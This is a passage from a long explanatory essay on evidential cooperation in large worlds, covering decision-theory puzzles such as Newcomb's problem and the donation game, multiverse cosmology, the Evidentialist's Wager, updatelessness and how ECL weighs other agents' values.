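# Evidential cooperation in large worlds and how it changes the value of interventions

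## What is evidential cooperation in large worlds?

Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) is an idea in decision theory and ethics about how to treat the values of beings too far away ever to meet. If the universe is large enough, it contains a great many civilisations that will never have contact with ours, and some of their members reason much as people here do. Suppose someone on Earth helps what these distant agents care about, where an "agent" is anything that makes choices, such as a person, an alien or a machine. They will never learn of her help. But her choice is evidence that others who reason as she does also choose to help, and some of them are in a position to help what she cares about. On some theories of rational choice, that evidence gives her a reason to help.

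*Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) was the first full treatment of the idea. If Oesterheld is right, an intervention that serves many different value systems is worth more than its local effects, because choosing it is evidence that similar agents elsewhere choose interventions that serve our values.

### The donation game

The argument starts from a game that the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter tried on his friends and wrote up in *Scientific American* in 1983. In Oesterheld's simplified version, 20 people receive the same letter. Each must reply once, with either C (cooperate) or D (defect), without talking to the others. Answering C adds $2 to every other player's payoff, while answering D adds $5 to the player's own. Each player cares only about her own bank balance. Hofstadter explains in the letter that he picked the players because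 they think alike about odd problems like this one.

| A player's own answer | All 19 others answer C | All 19 others answer D |
|---|---|---|
| C | $38 | $0 |
| D | $43 | $5 |

D pays $5 more than C whatever the other players do. If k of them answer C, a player who answers C gets 2k dollars and a player who answers D gets 2k + 5. Game theorists therefore call D the dominant strategy. But if all 20 players answer D, they get $5 each, when they could have had $38 each by all answering C.

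Now suppose the other 19 players are exact copies of you, reading the same letter in identical rooms. D still dominates, but that is now a much weaker reason to choose it. Deterministic copies in the same situation cannot answer differently, so the only possible outcomes are $38 and $5. Small differences between the copies, such as a forgotten childhood memory or a letter in another font, hardly matter. As the differences grow, your answer becomes weaker evidence about the others' answers, though it may still be some evidence.

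How strong does the evidence have to be? Write p for the chance that any given other player cooperates if I cooperate, and q for that chance if I defect. Cooperating brings an expected 38p dollars and defecting an expected 38q + 5. So C is the better choice when

p − q > 5/38, or about 13 percentage points.

A player who thinks the chances are 60% and 40% expects $22.80 from C and $20.20 from D, so she should cooperate. At 55% and 45%, she expects $20.90 from C and $22.10 from D, so she should defect.

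The later literature calls this difference, p − q, *acausal influence*. It is how much more likely a distant agent is to take the analogous act, given that one takes it oneself, and is usually written c(i) for a civilisation labelled i. The word "influence" is a little misleading, since nothing travels from one player to another. The difference measures a change in what a reasonable person should believe about the players, not a long-run frequency. If two agents made the same choice in every game, a record of those games would show no correlation because neither agent's choice ever varied. Yet someone who didn't know their choices beforehand could learn a lot about one agent's choice from the other's.

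Hofstadter called cooperating on these grounds *superrationality*. Oesterheld explains that the "super" means inclusive, as in "superorganism", rather than unusually clever. Hofstadter argued that a rational player works out how to answer the letter just as a pupil works out 507 divided by 13, and so should expect everyone else who reasons properly to get the same result.

Most of his friends didn't see it that way, at least at first. He expected a majority to cooperate, but the early replies strongly favoured D. One friend, Scott Buresh, took the thought about similarity seriously and still defected. He noticed that he felt like cooperating about a third of the time, assumed the others were like him, and concluded that six or seven people would cooperate, in which case D pays better. He used his own thinking as evidence about the others but treated their number as settled when he chose,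 whereas a superrational player would keep using that evidence right up to the choice.

Sometimes a player can be almost certain how many of the others will cooperate. Oesterheld imagines a postal worker who has watched these games for years and predicts the answers almost perfectly. He tells a player on her way to post a C that 18 of the 19 others will defect. Her own choice then tells her almost nothing new about them, so she loses her reason to choose C, unless she committed to it in advance. People on Earth often have similar information about each other, because they know their neighbours' habits and reputations and can make contracts. Oesterheld therefore thinks superrationality has little to offer in dealings between humans, but nobody has such information about the inhabitants of a galaxy beyond the reach of our telescopes.

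The influence that C needs also shrinks as the number of players grows. With n other players instead of 19, it is 5/(2n), which is 0.25 percentage points for a thousand others and 0.00025 percentage points for a million. If a player who cooperates gives up the same amount however many others there are, a very faint resemblance between the players is enough when the group is large.

### Two ways to choose

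Philosophers have long debated whether a player *should* count this kind of evidence, and they usually introduce the question with Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. A very reliable predictor has set out two boxes. The transparent one holds $1,000. The opaque one holds $1,000,000 if the predictor expected the player to take only that box, and nothing if the predictor expected her to take both. The contents are already fixed when she chooses whether to take only the opaque box or both.

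*Causal decision theory* (CDT) is the view that one should choose the act with the best expected causal effects. Taking the second box can't change what is in the first, and it adds $1,000 either way, so a follower of CDT takes both. *Evidential decision theory* (EDT) is the view that one should choose the act with the highest expected value when the act itself is treated as evidence. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, the expected payoff is $990,000 for taking only the first box and $11,000 for taking both, so a follower of EDT takes only the first.

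The donation game has the same structure. Sidney Nagel, another of Hofstadter's friends, lost sleep over the choice and finally defected. He reasoned as CDT does, that nothing he did would affect anybody else and so he might as well treat everything else as fixed. A follower of EDT would cooperate if p − q were more than 13 points. According to *Anthropic decision theory* (2011), causal decision theorists refuse to cooperate with agents they cannot interact with, while two evidential decision theorists can cooperate if each thinks it likely that they will reach the same decision. EDT isn't the only theory on which cooperation makes sense here, and philosophers have not settled which theory is right. ECL needs some theory on which evidence of this kind counts.

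### How large is the world?

It also needs a great many players. Astronomers can see only as far as light has travelled since the big bang, and so far they have found no life in that region except ours. The case for distant civilisations therefore depends on what lies beyond it. There are three main ways the world could be very large.

The simplest way the world could be large is for space to go on, perhaps forever. If space is infinite and filled with roughly the same sort of matter everywhere, then even a very improbable event, such as the evolution of a species that thinks about Newcomb's problem, happens again and again. The physicist Max Tegmark, whom Oesterheld cites, described this in 2003 as the simplest and most popular cosmological model.

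Another route is inflation, the theory that the very early universe went through a burst of extremely rapid expansion. In some versions, known as eternal inflation, this expansion never stops everywhere at once. It stops in patches, and each patch becomes its own universe, possibly with different physical constants. Under the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible result of a quantum event also occurs, each in its own branch of reality. Writers on ECL use "multiverse" loosely for all of these, including a single infinite space.

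Physicists are less sure of this than popular books may suggest. *Big Mysteries Survey* (Afshordi, Halper and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of 1,675 people reached in 2025 through the American Physical Society and its *Physics Magazine*. A slim majority, 51%, accepted inflation as the explanation of the early universe's uniformity, according to the University of Waterloo's *Largest-ever survey of physicists puts Standard Model of cosmology under scrutiny*. At a specialist conference a year earlier, the share was 44%. One can also accept inflation without accepting that it is eternal. The many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics drew 11%, against 35.7% for the Copenhagen interpretation, the traditional textbook view. When asked why the constants of nature permit life, 28.8% chose either a multiverse or intelligent design, so fewer must have chosen the multiverse alone. The most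 common answer, at 26%, was that the constants are brute facts.

This was an open online poll, not a random sample, so I wouldn't rely on the exact figures. The more serious limitation for ECL is that none of the cosmology questions were about the size of space, so the survey has no data on the route to a large world that requires the least exotic physics.

Still, only one of the routes has to be right. Oesterheld also argues that someone who gives even odds to other civilisations existing should plan mostly for the case where they do, because her decision matters much more there. This argument depends on her values. An average utilitarian, who cares about the average welfare of everyone who exists, makes a bigger difference in a small universe and should plan for that case instead.

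Even if any particular alien is very unlikely to resemble us, a large population probably contains many who do. Oesterheld compares this to a box of a million balls, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being blue. We can be confident that the box holds many blue balls, about a thousand. In *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, a set of replies to common objections, Nguyen and Aldred (2024) use the same comparison but note that it requires the chances to be at least somewhat independent. If they are fully dependent on each other, one's choice is probably not evidence about anyone else's, and ECL offers only a small chance of a large benefit, in the case where that choice is evidence about everyone's.

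If the world is infinite, it is hard to compare the value of cooperating and defecting. If infinitely many copies of an agent each gain a dollar, the total is infinite, and it is no larger if each gains two. Cooperating and defecting are therefore equally good by this measure. Nguyen and Aldred answer that this is a problem for anyone who adds up value across an infinite world, not just for those who accept ECL. That seems fair, but it doesn't solve the problem.

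### The argument assembled

Each of these ideas changes very little on its own. A multiverse that nobody can affect gives people no reason to act differently, and real dilemmas rarely involve near-copies of oneself. Together, the ideas lead to the following argument.

1. The universe contains very many civilisations that can never affect one another causally.
2. Some agents in those civilisations reason about choices like this one much as we do, so our decision is evidence about theirs.
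3. A rational agent counts such evidence when she chooses.
4. Many of these agents want different things from what we want, but they and we hold *universe-wide values*: values that care about what happens everywhere, including places one can never affect causally.
5. Agents can sometimes do a great deal for the values of others at a small cost to their own.
6. So, if the evidence is strong enough relative to the cost, an agent serves her own values better by taking such opportunities than by passing them up.

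Cooperation of this kind depends on agents caring about what happens far away and on their values differing. Someone who cares only about her family, or only about Earth, gains nothing from a kindness in another galaxy, and nobody here can do anything for an alien who cares only about its own surroundings. If every similar agent wanted exactly what we want, there would be little to trade, because each could pursue the shared goal where she is.

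In Oesterheld's example, a woman cares only about reducing involuntary suffering, and very little of it is left in her world. She can either reduce suffering a bit further, worth 1 unit by her values, or help build a society of happy people who make art, do science and explore, worth 100 units to agents elsewhere who care about those things. Without cooperation, she would choose to reduce suffering. Far away, another agent cares mainly about art and interesting things. Her world is already full of them, but it also contains lonely people, wars and suffering wild animals, which she could help with little effort. Both gain from cooperating because they get diminishing returns on their own goals and could each do far more for the other's.

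Give the art lover the same numbers, 1 unit for her own values or 100 for the other's. If both look after themselves, each gets 1. If both help, each gets 100. With only the two of them in the picture, helping has the higher expected value as soon as it raises the chance that the other helps by more than one percentage point. (Comparing units between agents with different values is hard, as Oesterheld admits. The example takes for granted that it can be done.)

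The calculation gets harder when it includes other suffering reducers. Each of them who makes the same choice as the first woman gives up 1 unit of what she cares about, and each art lover who does so gains her 100. Suppose the two groups are equally large, but her choice is a thousand times stronger evidence about what other suffering reducers do than about what art lovers do. Then she should expect helping to lose more of what she cares about than it gains. The main dispute about ECL is how much our choices tell us about the choices of agents who don't share our values.

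### The difference from acausal trade

People often confuse ECL with *acausal trade*, which is exchange between agents that have no causal contact. Each agent predicts or models the other and decides whether to help based on that prediction. The usual example is two computer programs that can read each other's code and that each follow the rule "cooperate if and only if the other does". They risk getting stuck in an endless loop, because the first program must predict the second's prediction of the first, and so on.

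*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) studies programs called FairBots, which cooperate once they have proved that their partner will cooperate with them. Even if two FairBots run on separate computers with no causal link at the moment of choice, it is impossible for one to cooperate while the other defects.

ECL doesn't require any of this. The woman in the example doesn't know that any particular art lover exists, can't inspect anyone's reasoning, and attaches no conditions to her help. Instead of predicting what others will do by modeling them, she treats her own decision as evidence of theirs. Oesterheld regards superrationality as arguably a special case of acausal trade, in which what the agents know already implies that their decisions are correlated, so nobody needs to simulate anybody. This is why he recommends it to present-day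 humans, while discussions of acausal trade mostly concern superintelligent machines. However, superrational cooperation only works between agents who think alike, whereas a trader with a good enough model can deal with a partner whose mind is quite unlike its own.

### History of the idea

Oesterheld traces the argument for cooperating with someone who thinks as you do to Lawrence Davis in 1977 and Terence Horgan in 1981, before Hofstadter named it in his 1983 column. Gary Drescher gave it the most thorough treatment Oesterheld knew of in *Good and Real* (2006), where he called it "subjunctive reciprocity". Drescher also discussed many-worlds in the book but never connected the two subjects. Paul Almond in 2010 and Nick Bostrom in 2014 mentioned correlated choices between civilisations but did not develop the idea.

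Oesterheld came to the idea after a conversation with Lukas Gloor about decision theory and the multiverse. In his August 2017 paper, he called it multiverse-wide superrationality, or MSR. The current name came later, and older texts still use MSR.

More work followed in 2023. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) examines how agents who cannot communicate might settle on a compromise. *Implications of evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Finnveden, 2023) begins a series on the practical implications, including how much more a broadly beneficial intervention is worth and whether human choices resemble those of AI systems. In later criticism, *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding* (DiGiovanni, 2025) argues that humans and early AIs probably correlate much more with agents who share their values than with agents who don't.

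The field remains very small. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which published Oesterheld's paper, notes in its *Overview* of the literature that ECL is not currently one of its priorities. Oesterheld has turned to studying language models with Emery Cooper and Chi Nguyen. In *Acausal safety*, their project on the grant platform Manifund, they are trying to find out how these models reason about decision theory and whether training can make them better at it.

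## Which theories of rational choice support it?

ECL asks an agent to treat her own choice as evidence about what others choose, and most specialists in rational choice think she shouldn't. Yet the two main theories have nearly the same form. Causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT) both tell an agent to take the possible outcomes of an act, multiply the value of each by a probability, and pick the act with the highest total. MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues, in *The Evidentialist's Wager* (2021), write the two sums like this:

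- EDT: the value of act A is the sum, over all outcomes O, of P(O | A) × V(O).
- CDT: the value of act A is the sum, over all outcomes O, of P(A ⇒ O) × V(O).

V(O) is how much the agent values the outcome. P(O | A) is the probability of the outcome given that she does A, while P(A ⇒ O) is the probability that the outcome would come about if she were to do A. The two probabilities are usually equal. For example, flipping a switch makes light more likely on either reading. They differ when an act is a sign of something it doesn't cause.

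In the donation game, a follower of CDT holds the other 19 answers fixed when she compares her options, so D always earns her $5 more than C. A follower of EDT answers C if doing so raises the number of C's she should expect from the others by more than 2.5.

*Functional decision theory* (FDT), a newer view associated with Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Benjamin Levinstein, treats a decision as the output of a procedure that may be running in several places at once. The agent asks what would happen if this procedure returned "cooperate" everywhere it runs. She therefore cooperates with exact copies of herself. Whether she cooperates with players who only resemble her depends on how much of their reasoning counts as the same procedure, and nobody has a precise account of that.

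Under *updateless decision theory* (UDT), she should follow the plan she would have chosen before she learned the facts of her situation. In the plain donation game she has learned nothing about the others' answers, so she has the same reason to cooperate under UDT.

| Theory | What the agent considers | Donation game with similar players | ECL |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | What the act causes | D | No reason to help for the sake of distant agents' choices |
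| EDT | What the act is evidence for | C, if the evidence is strong enough | Help, on the same condition |
| FDT | What follows if her decision procedure gives this answer everywhere | C, if the others' procedures are close enough to hers | Help, as far as distant agents share the procedure |
| UDT | Which plan she would have chosen before learning more | C, even after some kinds of bad news | Help, even after some kinds of bad news |

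Oesterheld doesn't choose among the non-causal theories, because superrationality works in most of them. But he finds the arguments against causal decision theory much more convincing than the arguments for it. No experiment could settle the matter, because the theories disagree about what would have happened if a player had chosen differently, which nobody can observe. If a player cooperates with an exact copy of herself and wins, for example, a causal decision theorist will reply that the copy would have cooperated anyway and that she could have won more by defecting.

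### What philosophers think

The best data on philosophers' views concern Newcomb's problem, the choice between taking only the opaque box and taking both boxes. Robert Nozick, quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Newcomb's Problem*, found that almost everyone he asked thought the answer was obvious, but that they split almost evenly over which answer was right.

In the 2020 survey of philosophers, the latest available, 1,071 people answered the question about Newcomb's problem. Of these, 39% accepted or leaned towards taking both boxes, 31% towards taking one, and another 31% gave some other answer, according to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*. A further 714 skipped the question or said they didn't know the problem well enough. Decision theorists were much less divided. Of the 48 in the survey, 73% would take both boxes and 21% would take one, according to a breakdown in *2020 PhilPapers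 Survey Results*.

Newcomb's problem is roughly a prisoner's dilemma against an identical copy, so Oesterheld concluded from the 2009 survey that most philosophers reject superrationality. The 2020 figures support that conclusion for decision theorists but not for philosophers in general, only a plurality of whom would take both boxes. It's also possible to answer the two problems differently, and some authors think evidential reasoning is more compelling in cooperation problems than in Newcomb's. Still, anyone who acts on ECL is going against most specialists, and I'd want a good reason for doing that.

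### What a follower of CDT would commit to

CDT does recommend a limited form of cooperation with copies. In Oesterheld's example, a perfectly reliable predictor called Omega tells a player one morning that it will copy her atom by atom that night. The next day she will play the donation game against 19 copies, with payouts a thousand times higher. Omega leaves her a book on how to commit to any action by self-hypnosis.

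Suppose she follows CDT and doesn't care how much money her copies get. If she does nothing, everyone defects tomorrow and she gets $5,000. But she hasn't been copied yet this morning, so any change she makes to her mind now will carry over to every copy. By committing to cooperate, she *causes* all 19 copies to cooperate too and gets $38,000, so under CDT she should read the book.

Instead of making a new commitment each time, she could adopt a general rule. From now on, she would do whatever she would have committed to today if she had thought of the situation in advance. She would then often behave as if she had given up CDT. She would take one box from any predictor who studies her after today, but she would still take both from a predictor who finished studying her yesterday.

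The same limit keeps her from cooperating with distant aliens. Under CDT, she has reason to commit only if the commitment has effects. The aliens' minds don't descend from hers, so nothing she does to her own mind can change how they choose.

Oesterheld sees one exception under the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which a person constantly splits into near-copies in separate branches. All the copies that come after a commitment inherit it, so a causal decision theorist who commits today to cooperating with her future selves will cooperate with a very large number of agents whom she can't contact. This result is weaker than ECL because it depends on an interpretation that only a small minority of respondents to the *Big Mysteries Survey* favoured. These agents also start out with her values, so they have less to gain from each other than she and an alien would, although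 people's values can change a good deal over decades.

### The chewing-gum objection

One old complaint about EDT is that it gives terrible medical advice. Philosophers call the relevant cases *medical Newcomb problems*, and Oesterheld takes his example from Yudkowsky. A study finds that people who chew gum are far more likely to die of throat abscesses before the age of 50 than people who don't. A second study finds that most gum-chewers carry a gene, CGTA, which makes people prone to abscesses and also gives them a taste for gum. Chewing kills some of the bacteria that form the abscesses. The death rates are:

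| | With the gene | Without the gene |
|---|---|---|
| Chews gum | 89% die | 8% die |
| Doesn't chew gum | 99% die | 11% die |

Gum helps in both columns, so chewing it seems the obvious choice. But suppose that 95% of chewers have the gene and only 5% of non-chewers do. Then about 85% of chewers die, compared with 15% of non-chewers. An agent who uses those two figures as her probabilities will avoid gum because avoiding it is evidence that she lacks the gene, even though chewing would protect her whether or not she has it. If evidential reasoning leads to this choice, perhaps no one should trust it in the donation game either.

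Oesterheld first replies that the two correlations have different sources. The gene causes both the chewing and the abscesses. When two agents reason alike, their decisions can be correlated without a common cause, because a procedure that leads to C in one place also leads to C elsewhere, much as two calculators give the same answer to a sum. A decision theory can count the second kind of correlation and ignore the first. Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, a forerunner of FDT, does this, and so does a variant of CDT by the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn. Both recommend chewing the gum and cooperating with similar agents.

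This reply defends superrationality but not EDT, which evaluates an act by how probable outcomes are given that act, regardless of where the correlation comes from. A defender of EDT needs the other reply, which Arif Ahmed discusses at length in *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014). The gene makes people chew by giving them a desire for gum. An agent who notices this desire in herself already has the evidence about her genes. If she then decides by thinking through the two studies, her decision gives her no further evidence about her genes. Oesterheld compares this to a wet lawn, which is no sign of rain to someone who knows that the sprinkler has been on.

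Suppose she estimates, from how much she likes gum, that she has a 60% chance of having the gene, and her decision doesn't change that estimate. Her chance of dying young is then 56.6% if she chews and 63.8% if she doesn't, so under EDT, she should chew.

How well this works depends on how the gene acts. If it influenced people's reasoning in a way they couldn't notice, their decisions might still be evidence of whether they have the gene. But that seems to me a much stranger case than the one in the study, and it's less clear what an agent should do in it.

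In the donation game, knowing one's own reasons doesn't destroy the evidence, because the reasoning itself is what the players have in common. A player who knows exactly why she answered C has learned something about others who think the same way, but only about them. So if she cooperates for superrational reasons with 19 people who make fun of superrationality, she should expect no more cooperation from them than before.

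An agent also cannot exempt herself from this reasoning. Oesterheld imagines a player called Dennis who decides that the rational rule is "cooperate, unless your name is Dennis". The other players have no reason to exempt Dennis, but if they reason as he does, each will exempt themselves. His choice is evidence that they will do so and not cooperate.

### The Evidentialist's Wager

Someone who finds CDT more plausible may still have a reason to act on EDT. MacAskill and colleagues begin with a version of Newcomb's problem in which the boxes hold medicine. Box A contains one dose of a cure for a fatal disease. Box B contains ten doses if a predictor who is right 99% of the time expected the agent to take only B. Otherwise, Box B is empty.

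Under CDT, taking both boxes saves one more life than taking only B. Under EDT, taking only B saves an expected 9.9 lives and taking both saves 1.1, a difference of 8.8, so the stakes are 8.8 times higher than under CDT. An agent who is 99% confident in CDT and weights each theory's stakes by her confidence in it would still take both boxes. The stakes under EDT would have to be another 11.25 times larger for the two options to be equally good.

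"The Evidentialist's Wager" argues that a large world raises the stakes under EDT but not under CDT. If an agent's choice is evidence about what many other people facing similar problems will do, EDT also counts the lives those people save or lose. Suppose her choice to take one box in Newcomb's problem makes each of the others only one percentage point more likely to do the same. Then 1,025 of them are enough to favor one-boxing. Nick Bostrom has estimated that Earth alone could sustain 10^16 future human lives, and aliens would add to that number. So an altruist should usually act as EDT recommends, even if she thinks it's probably false. The argument also works for someone torn between CDT and FDT, because FDT counts these other people too. It doesn't work for someone who cares only about the lives at stake in her own problem.

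Two cases suggest that an agent should weigh decision theories by their stakes, rather than simply act on the one most likely to be true. In the first, box A is certain to be empty, and box B holds $1,000,000 only if the predictor expected the agent to take B alone. Under CDT, taking B alone is exactly as good as taking both boxes, while under EDT it is much better. Even an agent with 90% confidence in CDT therefore seems to have good reason to take B alone. MacAskill and colleagues also imagine a book from the distant future, on sale for $5, that proves which decision theory is correct. Paying for it looks sensible when lives are at stake, but an agent who considered only one theory would skip the book and do what that theory already recommends.

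These examples persuade me that uncertainty about decision theory should count for something, but it's harder to say how much. An agent who hedges between CDT and EDT needs a further theory of how to hedge, and she may be unsure about that one too, and so on without end. MacAskill and colleagues call this regress a major challenge and don't solve it. They conclude only that if one ought to hedge, one should generally do what EDT recommends.

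People who are unsure between two moral theories often have no common scale for comparing the stakes. For example, they may not know how many saved lives, on a theory that only counts consequences, weigh as much as one broken promise on a theory that forbids breaking promises. MacAskill and colleagues argue that CDT and EDT don't have this problem. The two theories differ in which probability they use, and neither determines what the agent values, so she can use the same V(O) in both sums.

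A critic may reply that this choice of scale biases the comparison. Total utilitarianism adds up everyone's welfare, and average utilitarianism takes the mean. If we scale the two to be equal in a world with one person, then giving a unit of welfare to each of a billion people counts a billion times more under the total view, so the total view prevails in nearly every case where the two conflict. Most people don't think this is a fair way to compare them.

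MacAskill and colleagues answer that their scale can also favour CDT. Suppose an agent can take one or both of two boxes of money for charity, and taking both gains $10,000 under CDT while taking one gains $9,600 under EDT. Suppose also that she has an evil twin who always makes the same choice for half the amounts, and gives his winnings to a cause that cancels the good hers do, dollar for dollar. The stakes fall to $4,800 under EDT and stay at $10,000 under CDT.

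So the scale doesn't guarantee that EDT wins. But MacAskill and colleagues also say that such cases are "few and far between", because if an agent's choice is correlated with one other person's, it is probably correlated with a great many people's. In a large world, then, EDT nearly always wins, which was the critic's complaint. I still think using the same values in both sums is the most natural comparison. If a choice affects one life according to one theory and bears on a billion according to another, it isn't obviously unfair to let that difference matter.

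An infinite universe makes this more extreme. There may be infinitely many correlated agents, and infinite totals can't be compared by addition. One proposal is to consider larger and larger regions around the agent and ask which act has the higher expected value in every region beyond a certain size. Under this test, the stakes under EDT grow without limit, so *any* confidence in EDT above zero is enough. Some readers will take that as a reason to distrust the argument. The test also conflicts with the plausible principle that a world is better if it is better for some people and worse for none.

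The Wager also assumes that the people whose choices correlate positively with the agent's outnumber those whose choices correlate negatively. MacAskill and colleagues think this is the natural assumption for anyone with no reason to think she is special. If it were false, even EDT would recommend taking both boxes.

Even if the Wager succeeds, it isn't enough to justify ECL. Everyone in the medicine example wants to save lives, so evidence that the others will do so is good news by the agent's own values. In ECL, the agent gives up something she values to help agents who want something else. Whether EDT recommends this depends on how much evidence her choice gives her about what those agents will do.

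### How learning more can undo cooperation

A player's own choice is useful evidence about what others will choose only while she doesn't already know. In Oesterheld's example, a devious postal worker tells a player that 18 of the 19 others will defect. She now expects one other player to cooperate whatever she does, which takes away her reason to cooperate, since she gets $2 if she cooperates and $7 if she defects.

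Every player hears a tip like this. Each does better by acting on it, so nearly all of them defect, although without the tips they might have got $38 each. Good news would have the same effect, because a player who learns that all the others are cooperating can get $43 instead of $38 by defecting. Oesterheld sums this up as "lack of knowledge is evidential power", adapting a phrase of Paul Almond's.

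Real behaviour shows some sign of superrational reasoning. In a version of the prisoner's dilemma devised by Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky, players defected 97% of the time when they knew that the other person had defected, 84% when they knew that the other had cooperated, and 63% when they didn't know. Someone who would defect in either case has no causal reason to cooperate when she doesn't know which case she is in. Oesterheld points out that superrational reasoning would explain the pattern, but the standard explanation is that people are irrational. He doesn't think that most people have strong superrational intuitions in everyday life.

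Information about the world can cause the same problem as information about other players. In a thought experiment called *counterfactual mugging*, Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives her $10,000, but only if it predicts that she would have paid on tails. The coin lands tails, and the agent must decide whether to pay.

Before the toss, she would have been glad to commit to paying, because the commitment was worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950 in expectation. Once she knows the coin landed tails, paying costs her $100 and gets her nothing. Under both CDT and ordinary EDT, she should keep the money.

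Oesterheld favours *updatelessness* as the remedy. An updateless agent chooses what she would have committed to before she learned some piece of information, so she pays Omega and answers C despite the postal worker's tip. She still uses what she learns. If she bites into a foul-tasting apple, she throws it away, because "throw it away if it tastes foul" is the plan she would have made beforehand. Her behaviour is unusual only in the rare cases where having a plan is useful in situations other than the one she turns out to be in.

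An obvious objection is that she never made the commitment. The coin has already landed tails, and she could have received the $10,000 only if it had landed heads. Oesterheld argues for updatelessness on the grounds that an agent who had reasoned correctly all along would have adopted it as a general policy before meeting Omega. This is a good argument for adopting it now, with respect to things one hasn't learned yet, but a weaker one for acting as though one had adopted it years ago. Oesterheld admits that other defences, which would cover the past as well, are more complicated and not well established.

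### What an evidential agent wants to know

A more surprising objection comes from Finnveden, who argues in *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?* (2023) that a follower of EDT who could redesign herself would not become updateless while keeping the rest of EDT.

Alice and Bob each build a machine to play a prisoner's dilemma for them, in which a machine can pay $1 to send the other side $10. Neither side can see what the other has built. Alice can build a machine that always defects or one that follows updateless EDT. She thinks Bob is equally likely to build either kind, and that two updateless machines would almost certainly make the same choice. She also thinks that her choice of machine tells her nothing about which machine Bob builds or what it will do.

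If Alice built an updateless machine, it would cooperate, because it would calculate that paying $1 for a 50% chance of $10 yields an expected net gain of $4. But Alice doesn't think building it would make Bob's side any more likely to pay. She expects she would just lose the dollar, so she builds a machine that defects.

Finnveden suspects that this holds in general. A follower of EDT wants her successor to help the agents she was correlated with when she made the choice, not agents that only the successor is correlated with. Building an updateless machine might have much better results if the two sides could inspect each other's machines, but Finnveden sets such cases aside. The result weakens the claim that anyone who starts with EDT will choose to become updateless, though it doesn't show that updatelessness is irrational.

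The same article discusses when a follower of EDT would pay to learn more about her correlations. In symmetrical cases, as common sense suggests, she would pay if the information is worth more than it costs. Suppose two agents can each pay $1 to send the other $3, and that their influence on each other is either 0.5 or 0.1, with equal probability. Always sending the money loses each of them 10 cents on average. Finding out first, and sending it only if the influence is 0.5, gains each of them 25 cents on average, minus the cost of finding out. They should therefore investigate if it costs each of them less than 25 cents.

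When influence runs in only one direction, agents may do better to help someone other than the person they influence. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol can each pay $1 to send $3 to either of the others. Alice thinks that her choice is evidence about Bob's, Bob thinks that his is evidence about Carol's, and Carol thinks that hers is evidence about Alice's, each with a strength of 0.5. None of them sees any influence in the other direction. Alice does best to help Carol, who thinks she has influence over Alice. This is evidence that Bob will help the person who thinks she has influence over him, which is Alice, so she pays $1 and expects $1.50 in return. If Alice helped Bob instead, that would be evidence that Bob helps Carol, which doesn't benefit Alice.

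The strength of 0.5 reflects uncertainty about each link, which is equally likely to be complete or absent, independently of the others. Now suppose each of them can buy information for 10 cents. Alice can find out whether she has influence over Bob, or whether Carol has influence over her. Alice's choice of policy is evidence that Bob adopts the matching one.

| Alice's policy | She expects to pay | She expects to receive | Net gain |
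|---|---|---|---|
| Send to Carol without checking | $1.00 | $1.50 | $0.50 |
| Check her influence over Bob, and send to Carol only if it exists | $0.60 | $0.75 | $0.15 |
| Check Carol's influence over her, and send to Carol only if it exists | $0.60 | $1.50 | $0.90 |

Checking her own influence over Bob backfires for Alice because Bob, reasoning the same way, checks his influence over Carol and half the time sends Alice nothing. If Alice instead checks Carol's influence over her, Bob checks Alice's influence over him and sends her the money in exactly the cases where her choice made a difference. So an agent deciding whom to help should ask who could get evidence about her from their own choices. Finnveden calls this conclusion "quite wild" and is still puzzled by it.

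Alice mustn't take her own decision into account when she estimates Carol's influence over her. If she does, the estimate is always zero, because her decision is already a known fact. Finnveden shows that, when nobody is predicting anybody, information that isn't a consequence of her own act doesn't bias the estimate this way. Such information may raise or lower the estimate, but doesn't change it on average.

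A follower of ordinary EDT may still have reason to avoid some information. Suppose Alice and Bob each have a 50% chance of becoming powerful, and each would like whichever of them succeeds to look after the other's interests too. Both gain from this arrangement while they don't know who will succeed. But if Alice learns that she is the one before she can commit to the arrangement, she may no longer have any reason to help Bob.

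## Whom does it tell an agent to help?

An agent who accepts ECL still has to decide how much weight to give strangers' values relative to her own. Oesterheld answers this for the simplest case, in which a group of agents all face the same choice and choose alike.

### The symmetric case

There are n agents, and each wants something different. Each agent can either produce b_u units of what she wants, or pick k members of the group at random and produce b_other units of what each of them wants.

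If everyone looks after herself, an agent gets b_u, all of it from her own act, since the others' goals have nothing to do with hers. If everyone helps, each of the n agents picks her with probability k/n. She can therefore expect n × k/n = k of them to pick her, and each gives her b_other. Because the choices always match, these are the only two possibilities, and helping is better when

k × b_other > b_u.

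So an agent who can produce 10 units for herself or 11 for a single stranger should help the stranger. She still cares only about her own goal, but she gives other agents' goals equal weight because that policy achieves the most for her own. This conclusion doesn't depend on the size of the group, n, or on how many agents elsewhere refuse to help.

Oesterheld admits that the assumptions behind this result are unrealistic:

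- Every agent's choice matches every other's with certainty. Real correlations would mostly be weak, and DiGiovanni expects them to be much weaker between agents with different values.
- Everyone faces the same options, with the same costs and benefits.
- The agents' goals are unrelated, so that a gain for one is neutral, on average, for the rest.
- Everyone can gain equally from what happens in other universes.
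- A unit of value means the same for every agent.

The third assumption matters less than it seems to. Suppose that m of the n agents share the same goal. That goal gets m × b_u if nobody helps and m × k × b_other if everybody helps. The m cancels, so the condition for helping stays the same. The condition would change if an agent's choice were better evidence about the choices of the m agents who share her goal than about those of the others, which is why the first assumption matters so much.

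### Help without reciprocity

The agents in this calculation pick whom to help at random, so an agent may get help from agents other than the ones she helps. Most cooperation on Earth, by contrast, depends on people returning each other's help.

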